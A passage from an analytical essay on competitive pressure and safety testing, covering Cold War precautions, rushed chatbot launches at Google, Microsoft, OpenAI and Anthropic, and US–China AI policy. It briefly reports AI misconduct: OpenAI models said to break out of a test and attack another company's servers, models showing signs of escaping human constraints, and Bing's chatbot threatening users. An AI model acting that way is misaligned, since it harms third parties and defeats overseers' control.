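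The Air Force also liked airborne alert because pilots preferred flying to waiting, and because constant use would wear bombers out sooner and lead to new ones. The Air Force resisted hardened shelters, which would have protected bombers without flying bombs over people. Officers objected to the cost, perhaps $10 billion or more, but Kaplan thinks they really opposed shelters because they would have weakened the case for dispersal and airborne alert.

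Fear of surprise attack would probably have led to ground alert even without the missile gap forecasts, and perhaps to some airborne alert too. The inflated forecasts made the airborne alert flights seem more urgent and easier to justify. We can't reliably estimate how much of the blame for the Goldsboro accident belongs to the forecasts, but they bear very little for Palomares or Thule, which happened years after the agencies had corrected the numbers.

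### Was it prudent?

Defenders of these decisions say that officials had to act before they knew the truth, and that underrating the rival could have been fatal. A German bomb could have lost the Allies the war, while an unnecessary American bomb programme would have used money and scarce scientists, so even a small chance of a German bomb justified a large effort. Bird and Bird similarly call the missile estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". Analysts could not rule out hidden missiles until they had photographed nearly everywhere the missiles might be.

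That is a good defence of the Manhattan Project in 1942, when the Americans had almost no intelligence and Germany had the scientists. It also justifies much of the alarm of late 1957. It would be unfair to blame Compton for not knowing what was decided in Berlin in 1942, or the Gaither panel for lacking satellite photographs.

The defence weakens as evidence accumulates. Groves had the British assessment by early 1944, and the CIA had its count of six tests by the summer of 1958, so criticising how they treated that evidence does not rely on hindsight. The Air Force raised its 1963 forecast in 1960 although nobody had found an operational launch site away from the test range. Some SAC intelligence officers explained the lack of evidence by claiming that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. By that reasoning, failing to find missiles could not lower the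 estimate.

Worst-case planning should also include the dangers of the precaution itself. The officers who briefed Eisenhower assumed the worst about a Soviet attack but took their own bombs to be almost as safe as possible. If they had planned for the worst in both cases, they would have asked what an aircraft breaking up in mid-air could do to a bomb's safety devices, and might have chosen shelters or fewer armed flights.

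A precaution against a rival may also make the rival more dangerous. According to RealClearHistory, the missile gap helped establish patterns in the arms race that lasted throughout the Cold War. Penkovsky warned in 1961 that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, so some build-up was coming anyway. But an American lead of about five to one gave Soviet leaders another reason to hurry.

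The best use of the fear was to pay for better information. Groves set up an intelligence group in late 1943, and Eisenhower approved the Corona reconnaissance satellite in February 1958, when forecasts of Soviet missiles were near their peak. Corona took two and a half years and more than a dozen attempts to work, but it then reduced the fear of Soviet missiles more than keeping any number of bombers in the air could have.

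## Chatbot launches and shorter tests, 2022–2025

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in an email to Elon Musk. Altman thought nobody could stop people from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed that a nonprofit hold the technology for the world's benefit and that the people building it earn about what a start-up pays. The email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, which he and Altman helped to found in December 2015.

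Within Google, Musk particularly feared the AI laboratory DeepMind. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, he wrote that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news", and two other founders described his concern that its head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this is high enmity, which makes a competitor more willing to give up safety to win. However, in an email that OpenAI later published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

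Private emails are better evidence of motive than speeches, although Altman was also trying to interest a rich backer. In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, so the trial did not settle what the founders intended (The Information, 2026).

OpenAI's founders, who wanted to beat Google, were right that it was a leader in the field. Its researchers did much of the work behind modern chatbots. But by late 2022 Google still had no public chatbot, which employees attributed partly to caution. Google stopped holding its products back once OpenAI launched a chatbot. The founders could still have been right about AGI, since a company can be slow to release chatbots and still be the first to build something far more powerful.

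### Google's code red

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks Google's leaders declared a "code red", an internal emergency that puts one goal ahead of other work. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, describes what happened next, drawing on internal documents and 18 current and former employees:

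- In December, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group that upholds Google's AI principles that some compromises might be necessary. Child safety still required a perfect score. For fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, 80 or 85% might be enough for a launch, instead of 99%.
- In February 2023, Google announced its chatbot, Bard. One employee wrote "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch" in an internal message group, and nearly 7,000 people viewed the note.
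- Shortly before the public launch in March, Google asked employees to try Bard. One found that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another that its advice on scuba diving could kill.

Bard had also made a factual error in a public demonstration. According to Tercek's *The AI Arms Race intensifies the bizarre dynamics*, Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors may have reacted less to the error than to the impression that Google had fallen behind. If so, the fall in the share price gave Google a reason to hurry more rather than to launch more carefully.

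Two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended blocking Bard's release. Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023) summarises a New York Times report in which people familiar with the process said that Gennai removed this recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to a committee of senior leaders. She also said it was not the reviewers' job to decide whether to proceed. The committee approved a limited "experimental" launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. On either account, the heads of product, research and business made the decision, and the reviewers had no power to block it.

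The evidence that competition caused the hurry is unusually good here, because Google behaved differently before and after a rival's launch. One former employee said that before the code red, even Google's own engineers could struggle to access its best models. But Google's oversight already had weaknesses. The company had pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team in 2020 and 2021, and two employees said that most ethics reviews of products were voluntary.

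There is much less evidence of harm. In April 2023 a nonprofit got Bard to produce misinformation on eight out of ten topics (Prakash, 2023, *With the right prompts Google's Bard can easily jump its guardrails*). The testers were trying to make Bard fail, and their result does not show that anyone acted on a false answer. Some people at Google thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots, and a spokesperson said commentators recognised how cautiously the company had released it.

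If Google feared that it would never catch up, it was wrong. Three years later, its Gemini 3 model alarmed OpenAI so much that Altman declared his own code red, a reversal Goldman (2025) noted at the time. Defenders of the 2022 decision can argue that Google recovered because it hurried. That is a fair argument for moving staff and computers to chatbots, but a weaker one for opening Bard to the public in March 2023, when a few more months of work might have made its answers less dangerous.

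### Microsoft's head start

Microsoft was rushing to release new AI models before ChatGPT came out. In about October 2022, John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, told the company's ethics and society team that the chief executive and chief technology officer were applying "very very high" pressure to get OpenAI's newest models to customers fast. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes a recording of the meeting. ChatGPT's success cannot explain that pressure, and OpenAI was Microsoft's partner. Microsoft was a distant second to Google in search and saw an opportunity to gain market share. It later told investors that each percentage point it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

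Montgomery said that because of this pressure, much of the ethics team would move to other parts of the company. The team shrank from about 30 members in 2020 to about seven after the October reorganisation, and Microsoft eliminated it in March 2023. The company kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and said that its overall investment in such work was growing.

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft released a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology. The speed of the release surprised Google, according to Mollman (2023). In long conversations, the chatbot threatened and insulted some users and told a journalist that it loved him. Microsoft then limited conversation length. Fortune (2023) judged the chatbot's safeguards insufficient.

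Microsoft eliminated the ethics team a month after the launch, so that decision couldn't have caused the problem. The earlier cut from about 30 people to seven might have contributed, but nobody has shown that a larger team would have found the problem, and many former members still worked elsewhere in Microsoft.

The evidence that Microsoft disregarded advice is better for another product, Bing Image Creator. The team warned in 2022 that the tool could imitate living artists almost perfectly, and proposed blocking their names. Employees said Microsoft launched it in several countries without blocking the names. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

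### From six months to a week

OpenAI's testing times come mostly from anonymous employees and outside testers who spoke to newspapers.

| Model | Reported time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Six months | Safety tests before release |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | One week | Tests for catastrophic risks |
| New models in early 2025 | Days, sometimes less than a week | The time that some staff and outside testers had |

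These figures measure somewhat different things, and they may exaggerate the fall in total testing because developers also test early versions of a model during training. OpenAI says more than 70 outside experts helped assess GPT-4o, and that it used weaknesses in earlier versions to design its tests. Still, several people who did the testing thought the final checks had become too short.

OpenAI's leaders set the launch date for GPT-4o before safety testing began. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* summarises a July 2024 Washington Post report in which three sources said that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. One source said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

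OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but that the launch had been stressful for staff, according to Futurism's *We basically failed at the process*. A member of the preparedness team, which handles catastrophic risks, said there had been enough time to finish the tests. But the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* also quotes a representative of that team who called the timing "squeezed" and said they were rethinking their whole approach.

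OpenAI apparently ran the tests it had planned. A compressed schedule mainly removes the time to repeat a test, investigate a strange result or fix any problems found. The party invitations are a worse sign than the short schedule, because they suggest the leaders did not expect any result to change the launch date. Longer testing would have added little protection if nobody was prepared to delay the launch because of the results.

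OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The timing suggests but does not prove that OpenAI wanted to announce before Google. A company might choose such a date for publicity without believing that waiting would do it lasting harm.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's testers now had days to do what had once taken months. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), the report drew on eight sources, all OpenAI staff or outside testers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one current tester called the change "reckless" and said this was a time for more caution. City AM attributes the shorter tests to competition with Google, Meta and Musk's company xAI. That is a reasonable inference, but more efficient testing methods could also shorten a schedule.

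OpenAI defended its evaluations by saying that automated tests had made them faster without making them weaker. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety framework. That framework also contained an exception for cases where a rival releases a dangerous model.

The defence that automation allows shorter testing is plausible for some tests. A computer can put thousands of biology questions to a model overnight and repeat them for each new version. But automation cannot speed up a trial in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help, and automated tests check only for dangers that somebody has already thought of. According to TechBriefly, testers found some of GPT-4's worrying abilities only after two months of work. At that pace, a one-week test would have missed them. Testers in 2025 knew better what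 to look for and might have found the same abilities faster, but their experience would help less with a new kind of danger.

OpenAI did not rush every check. Before it released gpt-oss, a model whose files anyone can download, it invited outside assessors to review its methods for estimating how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for harm. OpenAI says this process took several weeks.

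By December 2025 OpenAI also faced several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' suicides, and a new one over a murder-suicide in Connecticut. The company called the Connecticut deaths heartbreaking and said it was training ChatGPT to better recognise distress. These cases are not good evidence about the one-week tests, which concerned catastrophic risks and might not have found a danger to people in a mental health crisis even if they had run longer.

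### The code red of December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and it outperformed OpenAI's best model on several measures. On 1 December Altman sent staff a memo declaring a code red and calling for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Ten days later OpenAI released GPT-5.2, less than a month after its predecessor.

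OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the date forward because of pressure from competitors, The Verge reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*. Some employees reportedly asked for more time to improve the model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer and business products, denied that the code red explained GPT-5.2's release date. She said it had helped with the release but that the company had been building the model for many months. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that business customers had been trying the model for several weeks, so it must have existed before the memo.

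Both accounts can be true, because a company can bring forward the release of a model that is nearly finished. In that case, rivalry moved the launch by a few weeks at most. None of this shows that OpenAI shortened its safety tests. The employees reportedly wanted time to make the model better, which does not necessarily mean safer, and Simo said that OpenAI releases a model only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols.

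The code red also delayed work on advertising and on autonomous AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Such agents caused a series of incidents at OpenAI in 2026, so the race for chatbot users may have slowed a riskier kind of product for a while. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said the company had declared code reds before and described them as a way to focus staff on one goal, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025).

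Altman soon said that Gemini 3 had affected ChatGPT's figures less than he had feared, and that he expected the code red to end by January (Windows Central, *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*, 2025). Structural biologists made a similar mistake when they overestimated how often a rival would publish first.

### Anthropic waits a week

In mid-February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was days from release, might help someone make biological weapons unless the company added safeguards. Competitors were rushing out their own models, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025).

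Anthropic's testers were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California, and worked on the problem from a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts. They offered to finish in 72 hours without sleep so that the company could keep to its schedule. Amodei told them they would not do a good job that way and should take longer. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it a little late.

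Most of this account comes from Amodei, whose company benefits from a reputation for caution. But Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the technical report that accompanied the model, supports part of it. It says the first results showed "complex patterns", so the testers and a second internal team added several rounds of challenging each other's conclusions.

The concern also had some basis, because in trials with human participants the model gave people some help with tasks that stand in for weapons work. Anthropic decided that its existing safeguards were still adequate, but thought there was a substantial chance that its next model would need stronger ones. It did not repeat the human trials on the final version, but checked that this version's automated scores were in the same range as those of the earlier version used in the trials. This was a sensible use of automated tests,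 because the slower human trials had already shown how much help a model with such scores gave people.

Amodei called the delay "painful", but it did no visible commercial damage. By April Anthropic was on course for $2 billion in annual revenue, double the rate of four months earlier, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. Good coding products probably explain much of that growth. Even so, a developer in a fierce race could delay a release by a few days and keep its customers.

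Anthropic also had a written policy on what it must do if a model crossed a danger threshold, so the safety team already had an argument for waiting. The testers did not confirm the danger. If they had, the policy would have required stronger safeguards, and Anthropic would have had to weaken the model, block some answers or hold it back until those were ready. The delay of about a week does not show whether the company would have accepted one of several months. In February 2026 Anthropic softened the policy's central commitment because its rivals had made no similar promise, according to Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026).

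Governments now influence launch dates too. The Information reported that in June 2026 Altman told staff OpenAI would release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first because the US government had asked it to, and that officials would approve access customer by customer. Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to selected partners in April. In late 2026 developers still publish system cards for major models, but the cards are a poor guide to how long testing took. For example, the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes the stages of the release decision but not their length, and the public learned of the extra week only because Amodei told a reporter.

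## The race with China in American and European policy

Officials decide which chips a rival country can buy and which tests the law requires at home, though they rarely set an AI model's launch date. Since 2021, people in Washington have argued that the race with China is urgent in debates over chip exports and testing rules, sometimes to support opposing positions.

### The case for hurrying

In March 2021 a commission created by Congress warned that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired the 15-member group, which also included executives from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021).

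The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report* argued that advances in AI build on one another, so whoever moves first gains a significant advantage. It said that a machine that perceives and decides faster than a person is useful in any field, civilian or military, and that human operators could not stop AI-run cyberattacks or drone swarms without AI of their own. It also said the US armed forces could lose their technical edge within ten years. The report recommended that the government double its non-defence funding for AI research every year to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, and that the country stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips.

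The commission wanted the Defense Department to test AI more thoroughly because it expected commanders, Congress and the public to reject unreliable systems. It also proposed talks with rivals about how AI might destabilise a crisis. According to the South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*, it warned against cutting technological ties with China too broadly, because American universities and companies would lose scarce talent. The commission therefore accepted most of the urgency claim but not the premise that speed requires giving up caution.

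Leopold Aschenbrenner made a starker case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares the military advantage from superintelligence to the technology gap in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive. He argues that a dictator with such a lead could also make his rule permanent, because robot soldiers and police would never rebel.

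In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China was well behind the United States in AI but could catch up by building infrastructure faster and stealing American technology. China had added about as much electricity capacity in the previous decade as the whole United States has, and he considered American laboratories so insecure that Chinese spies could easily copy their methods or even a finished model. He thought China might then reach superintelligence first if it took less care than the Americans. He doubted that a treaty would hold, because either side could break it and gain a lasting lead within months.

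Aschenbrenner's analogy works better for a long lead than for a short one. If AI compresses a century of technological progress into ten years, a lead of two or three years equals the 20 to 30 years of technology that the coalition had over Iraq. A lead of two months equals only about 20 months of technology, which would not usually decide a war. He also argues that months could matter because the first superintelligent systems might disable an enemy's forces by hacking them, but that requires a very sudden jump in ability.

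Scott Bessent, Trump's Treasury secretary, has said that if China reached superintelligence first, it could disable American nuclear and cyber forces and keep the United States permanently subservient, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Sheehan said in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) that nuclear security specialists find this hard to believe, although he thinks the two countries do face a real prisoner's dilemma.

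Some people who want an American advantage do not favour moving at full speed. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises a RAND strategy for the approach to superintelligence that recommends keeping options open because nobody knows which path is best. The strategy includes spending on AI safety and on technology to verify agreements, which a government would need if it later wanted to slow down together with China.

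### Restricting chips and selling them

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Transformer, citing *Wired*, traces the controls to a small group of officials that included Jason Matheny, who had been a member of Schmidt's commission. That year Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, organised a classified simulation of an AI race with China, according to a summary of The Verge's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*. The players considered trade wars, real wars and the arrival of AGI. Sullivan has acknowledged that they did not consider that a later government might relax the controls.

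The urgency claim probably motivated these officials, since they accepted that American chipmakers would lose sales, and Axios reporters found in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials returned to the subject of China. The controls did not directly change testing, because they placed no duty on American developers. Any benefit to safety depended on developers using a longer American lead for safety work.

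American export controls also gave China a grievance, or at least an excuse. Chinese official writers now cite the controls as a reason why the two countries cannot cooperate on assessing AI's risks.

The Trump administration kept talking about a race while loosening controls on chip exports. In May 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, cited the need "to win the AI race" to justify selling advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. That summer the administration allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 chip to China, which angered many national security experts. Around the same time, it released an AI strategy with "Winning the Race" on its cover, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) points out.

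| | Restrict chip sales | Promote chip sales |
|---|---|---|
| What winning means | Reaching AGI before China | Having the world use American technology |
| What chips do for China | Help it train rival models | Keep it dependent on American suppliers |
| Companies in favour | Anthropic | Nvidia |

Banning chip sales to China and allowing them rest on different beliefs about AI. Selling chips to a rival is reckless if AGI is near and would give a decisive advantage. But if AI is more like electricity, a ban mostly costs Nvidia money and encourages China to make its own chips. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, which is consistent with allowing sales. The claim that America must win the race does not by itself support either policy.

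The companies' positions also fit their interests, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. China may have its own reasons to mislead. Transformer's *Don’t fall for China’s chip propaganda* suggests that Beijing may have dismissed the H20 before trade talks to obtain a more powerful chip. If so, Chinese officials exaggerated their country's strength, as Khrushchev had exaggerated the number of his missiles, but their aim was to buy American technology.

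Even people who use warlike language about AI sometimes argue for restraint. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Trump in a full-page *Washington Post* ad that America "must win the AI war". Two months later he, Eric Schmidt and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. They argued that an American attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence could provoke a Chinese cyberattack, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*.

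### The argument against testing rules

Companies used the China argument against regulation years before ChatGPT. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Facebook was then under scrutiny for a problem unrelated to China, a political consultancy's misuse of its users' data.

Opponents of California's SB 1047 used the China argument against it in 2024. The bill would have been the first American law to require developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. According to Transformer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, which left testing before release voluntary. His main stated objection was that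 the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how they were used, so it is unclear how much the China argument contributed.

The campaign's claim depends on how long the tests would have taken. Sacks later put the American lead at six to nine months. Anthropic's extra week of testing for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have used up at most 4% of that lead, while the six months that OpenAI spent testing GPT-4 could have used up nearly all of it. A law that required six months of idle waiting for every model would therefore have given China a real chance to catch up. But the leading developers already tested their models, and much of that work could overlap with training, so the added delay would probably have been much shorter.

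It is also hard to tell conviction from financial interest here. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies that the bill could have burdened, but its co-founder Marc Andreessen had also written that Chinese dominance was the greatest risk of AI, and he may have believed it. Even if he did, that doesn't show whether a testing law would have made America lose its lead.

On his first day in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to rival the best American ones in reasoning. Sacks then said R1 showed that Trump had been right, because Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. R1's success could not have prompted the revocation, which the Republican platform had promised the previous July, but it helped to justify the decision afterwards.

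Biden's order had required developers of the largest models to tell the government the results of their safety tests, though it did not make them wait for approval before a release. When the order was revoked in January 2025, the government lost that source of information. Reporting existing results is unlikely to have slowed a developer much.

R1 was good evidence that a Chinese company was close behind, but poor evidence that American safety rules were the reason, since those rules had been light. Dario Amodei instead argued that month that R1 made chip controls more important. Sacks's complaint that China would not restrain its own companies was also partly wrong. *AI 140 Trying to Hold the Line* notes that China requires testing before a model's release, largely to check that the model follows Chinese censorship rules. Those tests reveal little about whether a model could help someone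 build a weapon, but they can still delay a launch.

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for fewer regulatory barriers, quicker approval of data centres, more government purchases of AI and pressure on states not to regulate. It also told federal agencies to evaluate the most capable models for national security risks, but it placed no new duty on developers to test before release. Competition with China was a real aim of the plan, but companies also used that competition to argue for policies they already wanted. OpenAI's comments on the plan mention China more than 30 times, and cite the need to beat it even as a reason to let developers train models on copyrighted work.

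Congress was less easily persuaded to override state AI laws. The chief executive of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, warned that a patchwork of such laws would let China "surge ahead". In July 2025 the Senate nevertheless voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December negotiators left a similar override out of the annual defence bill, as Transformer reported. Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not cancel those laws itself, so developers' legal duties did not change immediately, but it gave states a reason to hesitate before passing more.

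The most direct federal pressure to test less came from Hegseth's military strategy in January 2026, which named testing among the blockers to remove. Yet by June the government was asking OpenAI to hold GPT-5.6 back from general release. The administration could consider China an urgent threat and still accept a delay when officials worried about a particular model.

### Who made the argument, and who paid

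Much of what the public knows about this lobbying comes from Transformer's 2026 investigation, which found that defence contractors, chipmakers, investors and AI developers each used the race with China to ask for different things. Palantir and Scale AI pressed for more military spending on AI, and the Pentagon's request for such spending rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022. After publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner started a fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres. A political group that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched in 2025 raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry.

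The investigation discloses its author's own connections. It draws on a forthcoming paper that she wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Transformer's editor Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the centre where she is a resident journalist. The foundation focuses partly on catastrophic risks, so it has an interest in discrediting arguments against safety rules. However, it also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations that the article names as influences on Biden's China policy, so she was willing to criticise a network that includes her own funder.

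An argument can be true even when people are paid to make it, but Scale AI would want military contracts whether or not China was about to take the lead. The money explains why the public hears the argument so often, and why repetition is poor evidence that it is true. Samm Sacks told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", though the Senate's vote of 99 to 1 is a fairly good counterexample.

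*Yellow Techno-Peril*, a peer-reviewed article, offers another reason the story spreads. It argues that talk of an AI arms race revives older Western fears of being overrun by China and treats the United States and China as opposed civilisations, which makes cooperation look impossible. This may help explain why some people accept the story quickly, but it isn't evidence of what China is doing.

### What China is trying to do

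China's most detailed plan for AI, the AI+ initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through manufacturing, science and other fields, partly to help an economy with a shrinking workforce. Transformer also notes that the government has made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a state-run project to build AGI would need.

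The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, is harder to interpret. It says that China will explore ways to develop AGI. *Transformer* considers this wording cautious, but Zilan Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, points out that the plan treats AGI separately from ordinary large models. In 2017 the same Chinese term could be read as just general-purpose AI. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", because the plan's summary doesn't mention AGI and the government's practical targets are about wider use of AI. But interest is growing among senior leaders. In April 2025 a scientist who thinks AGI must learn by acting in the physical world briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi Jinping.

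Chinese developers speak about AGI more openly than their government does:

- DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in a private meeting in May 2026 that he was committed to building AGI, according to a leaked transcript that Thompson describes.
- Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, also names AGI as its goal.
- Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", as jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports.
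- Alibaba announced in 2025 that it was pursuing superintelligence.

The leaked remarks are the best of this evidence, although Liang may have wanted money from the people he was addressing. Public statements are weaker evidence. Sheehan said in NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) that Alibaba was in reality selling cloud services. According to Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025), Zhipu's chief executive said superintelligence might arrive by 2030 but would probably surpass people only in some respects, which is a much weaker idea of superintelligence than the one Bessent fears.

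Judging by investment, China is not matching the American effort. The Chinese company Zhipu had raised about $2 billion up to and including its stock market flotation, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. China also has far less computing power. Money is an imperfect measure, though, because a company that copies successful methods can spend less than the one that discovered them.

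China is a close rival in model quality. Zhou Li's *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked fourth among the 189 models that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored higher than GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one test of how well models find security flaws in software. Anyone can download these Chinese models, and they cost a fraction as much to use as comparable American ones.

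Zhou concludes that the gap is narrowing, but he chose results that favor Chinese companies, and American developers have since released stronger models. One test of security flaws is also weak evidence of a model's general ability. The best open Chinese models remain some months behind the best American ones, consistent with Sacks's figure of six to nine months. Those who call for urgency are therefore right that a rival is close, but they have weaker grounds for assuming that the Chinese state is pursuing superintelligence as its main goal.

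### A rival that isn't aiming for superintelligence

Defenders of the urgency claim can reply that China's goals matter less than its abilities. Qian gives examples of Chinese laboratories that do what American ones would call early self-improvement but don't use the term. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in 2025 that its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax, a company that many in China consider purely commercial, said AI was writing 80% of its new code. A company that automates programming to save money could unintentionally build a system that improves AI.

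A country could also gain a military advantage without building superintelligence. Schmidt's commission worried mainly about better cyberattacks, faster decisions and wider use of AI in the armed forces, and the AI+ initiative, a plan to spread AI through every industry, could contribute to all three. This is probably the strongest reply to people who find the initiative reassuring.

Suspicion that China is hiding an AGI race needs a limit. If a plan that mentions AGI shows that China is racing, and a plan that doesn't shows that it is hiding the race, no document could count against the claim. American intelligence officers made that mistake when they failed to find Soviet missiles and supposed they were hidden in monasteries. Analysts can instead look at things that would differ if China were racing, such as whether the state takes over computing power from private companies, or how much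 of that power goes to training new models rather than serving customers. The evidence so far on state control of computing power suggests that there is no state race.

The reply also supports different policies from Aschenbrenner's. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics thinks Chinese companies are more serious about AGI than most people believe but see themselves as fast followers. He told Thompson that these companies expect American developers to solve the hard safety and security problems, and plan to build on that work. If he is right, an American developer that skips safety research to stay ahead leaves its Chinese rivals with less safety work to copy, while its progress in capability would still reach them.

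Chinese official writers have begun to describe the danger of losing control of AI in strong terms. On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's essay *How to Meet the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战, 2026). Qing writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people did not expect and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the warning eleven days later in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战, 2026).

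Qing asks for firm safety limits and human control, but also for room to innovate, and does not propose slowing down. Qing suggests that countries cooperate first on less sensitive matters, such as disaster relief and disease monitoring, and blames unilateral export controls for the lack of trust between great powers. *Qiushi* published the essay three days before Xi met Trump, so it may have been partly a diplomatic message, and the journal's view does not necessarily mean that policy has changed.

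Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the risks that worry Anthropic's researchers, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked another company's servers, Zhong Yan (2026) had blamed America's market-led approach in *Who Should Take the Blame for AI Losing Control?* (谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？), published on *Qiushi*'s website. Zhong also opposed any refusal to develop AI. These articles suggest that China's leaders know about the problem and would not dismiss it, but they are much weaker evidence that China would accept a binding limit on its own developers.

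### Europe's delay

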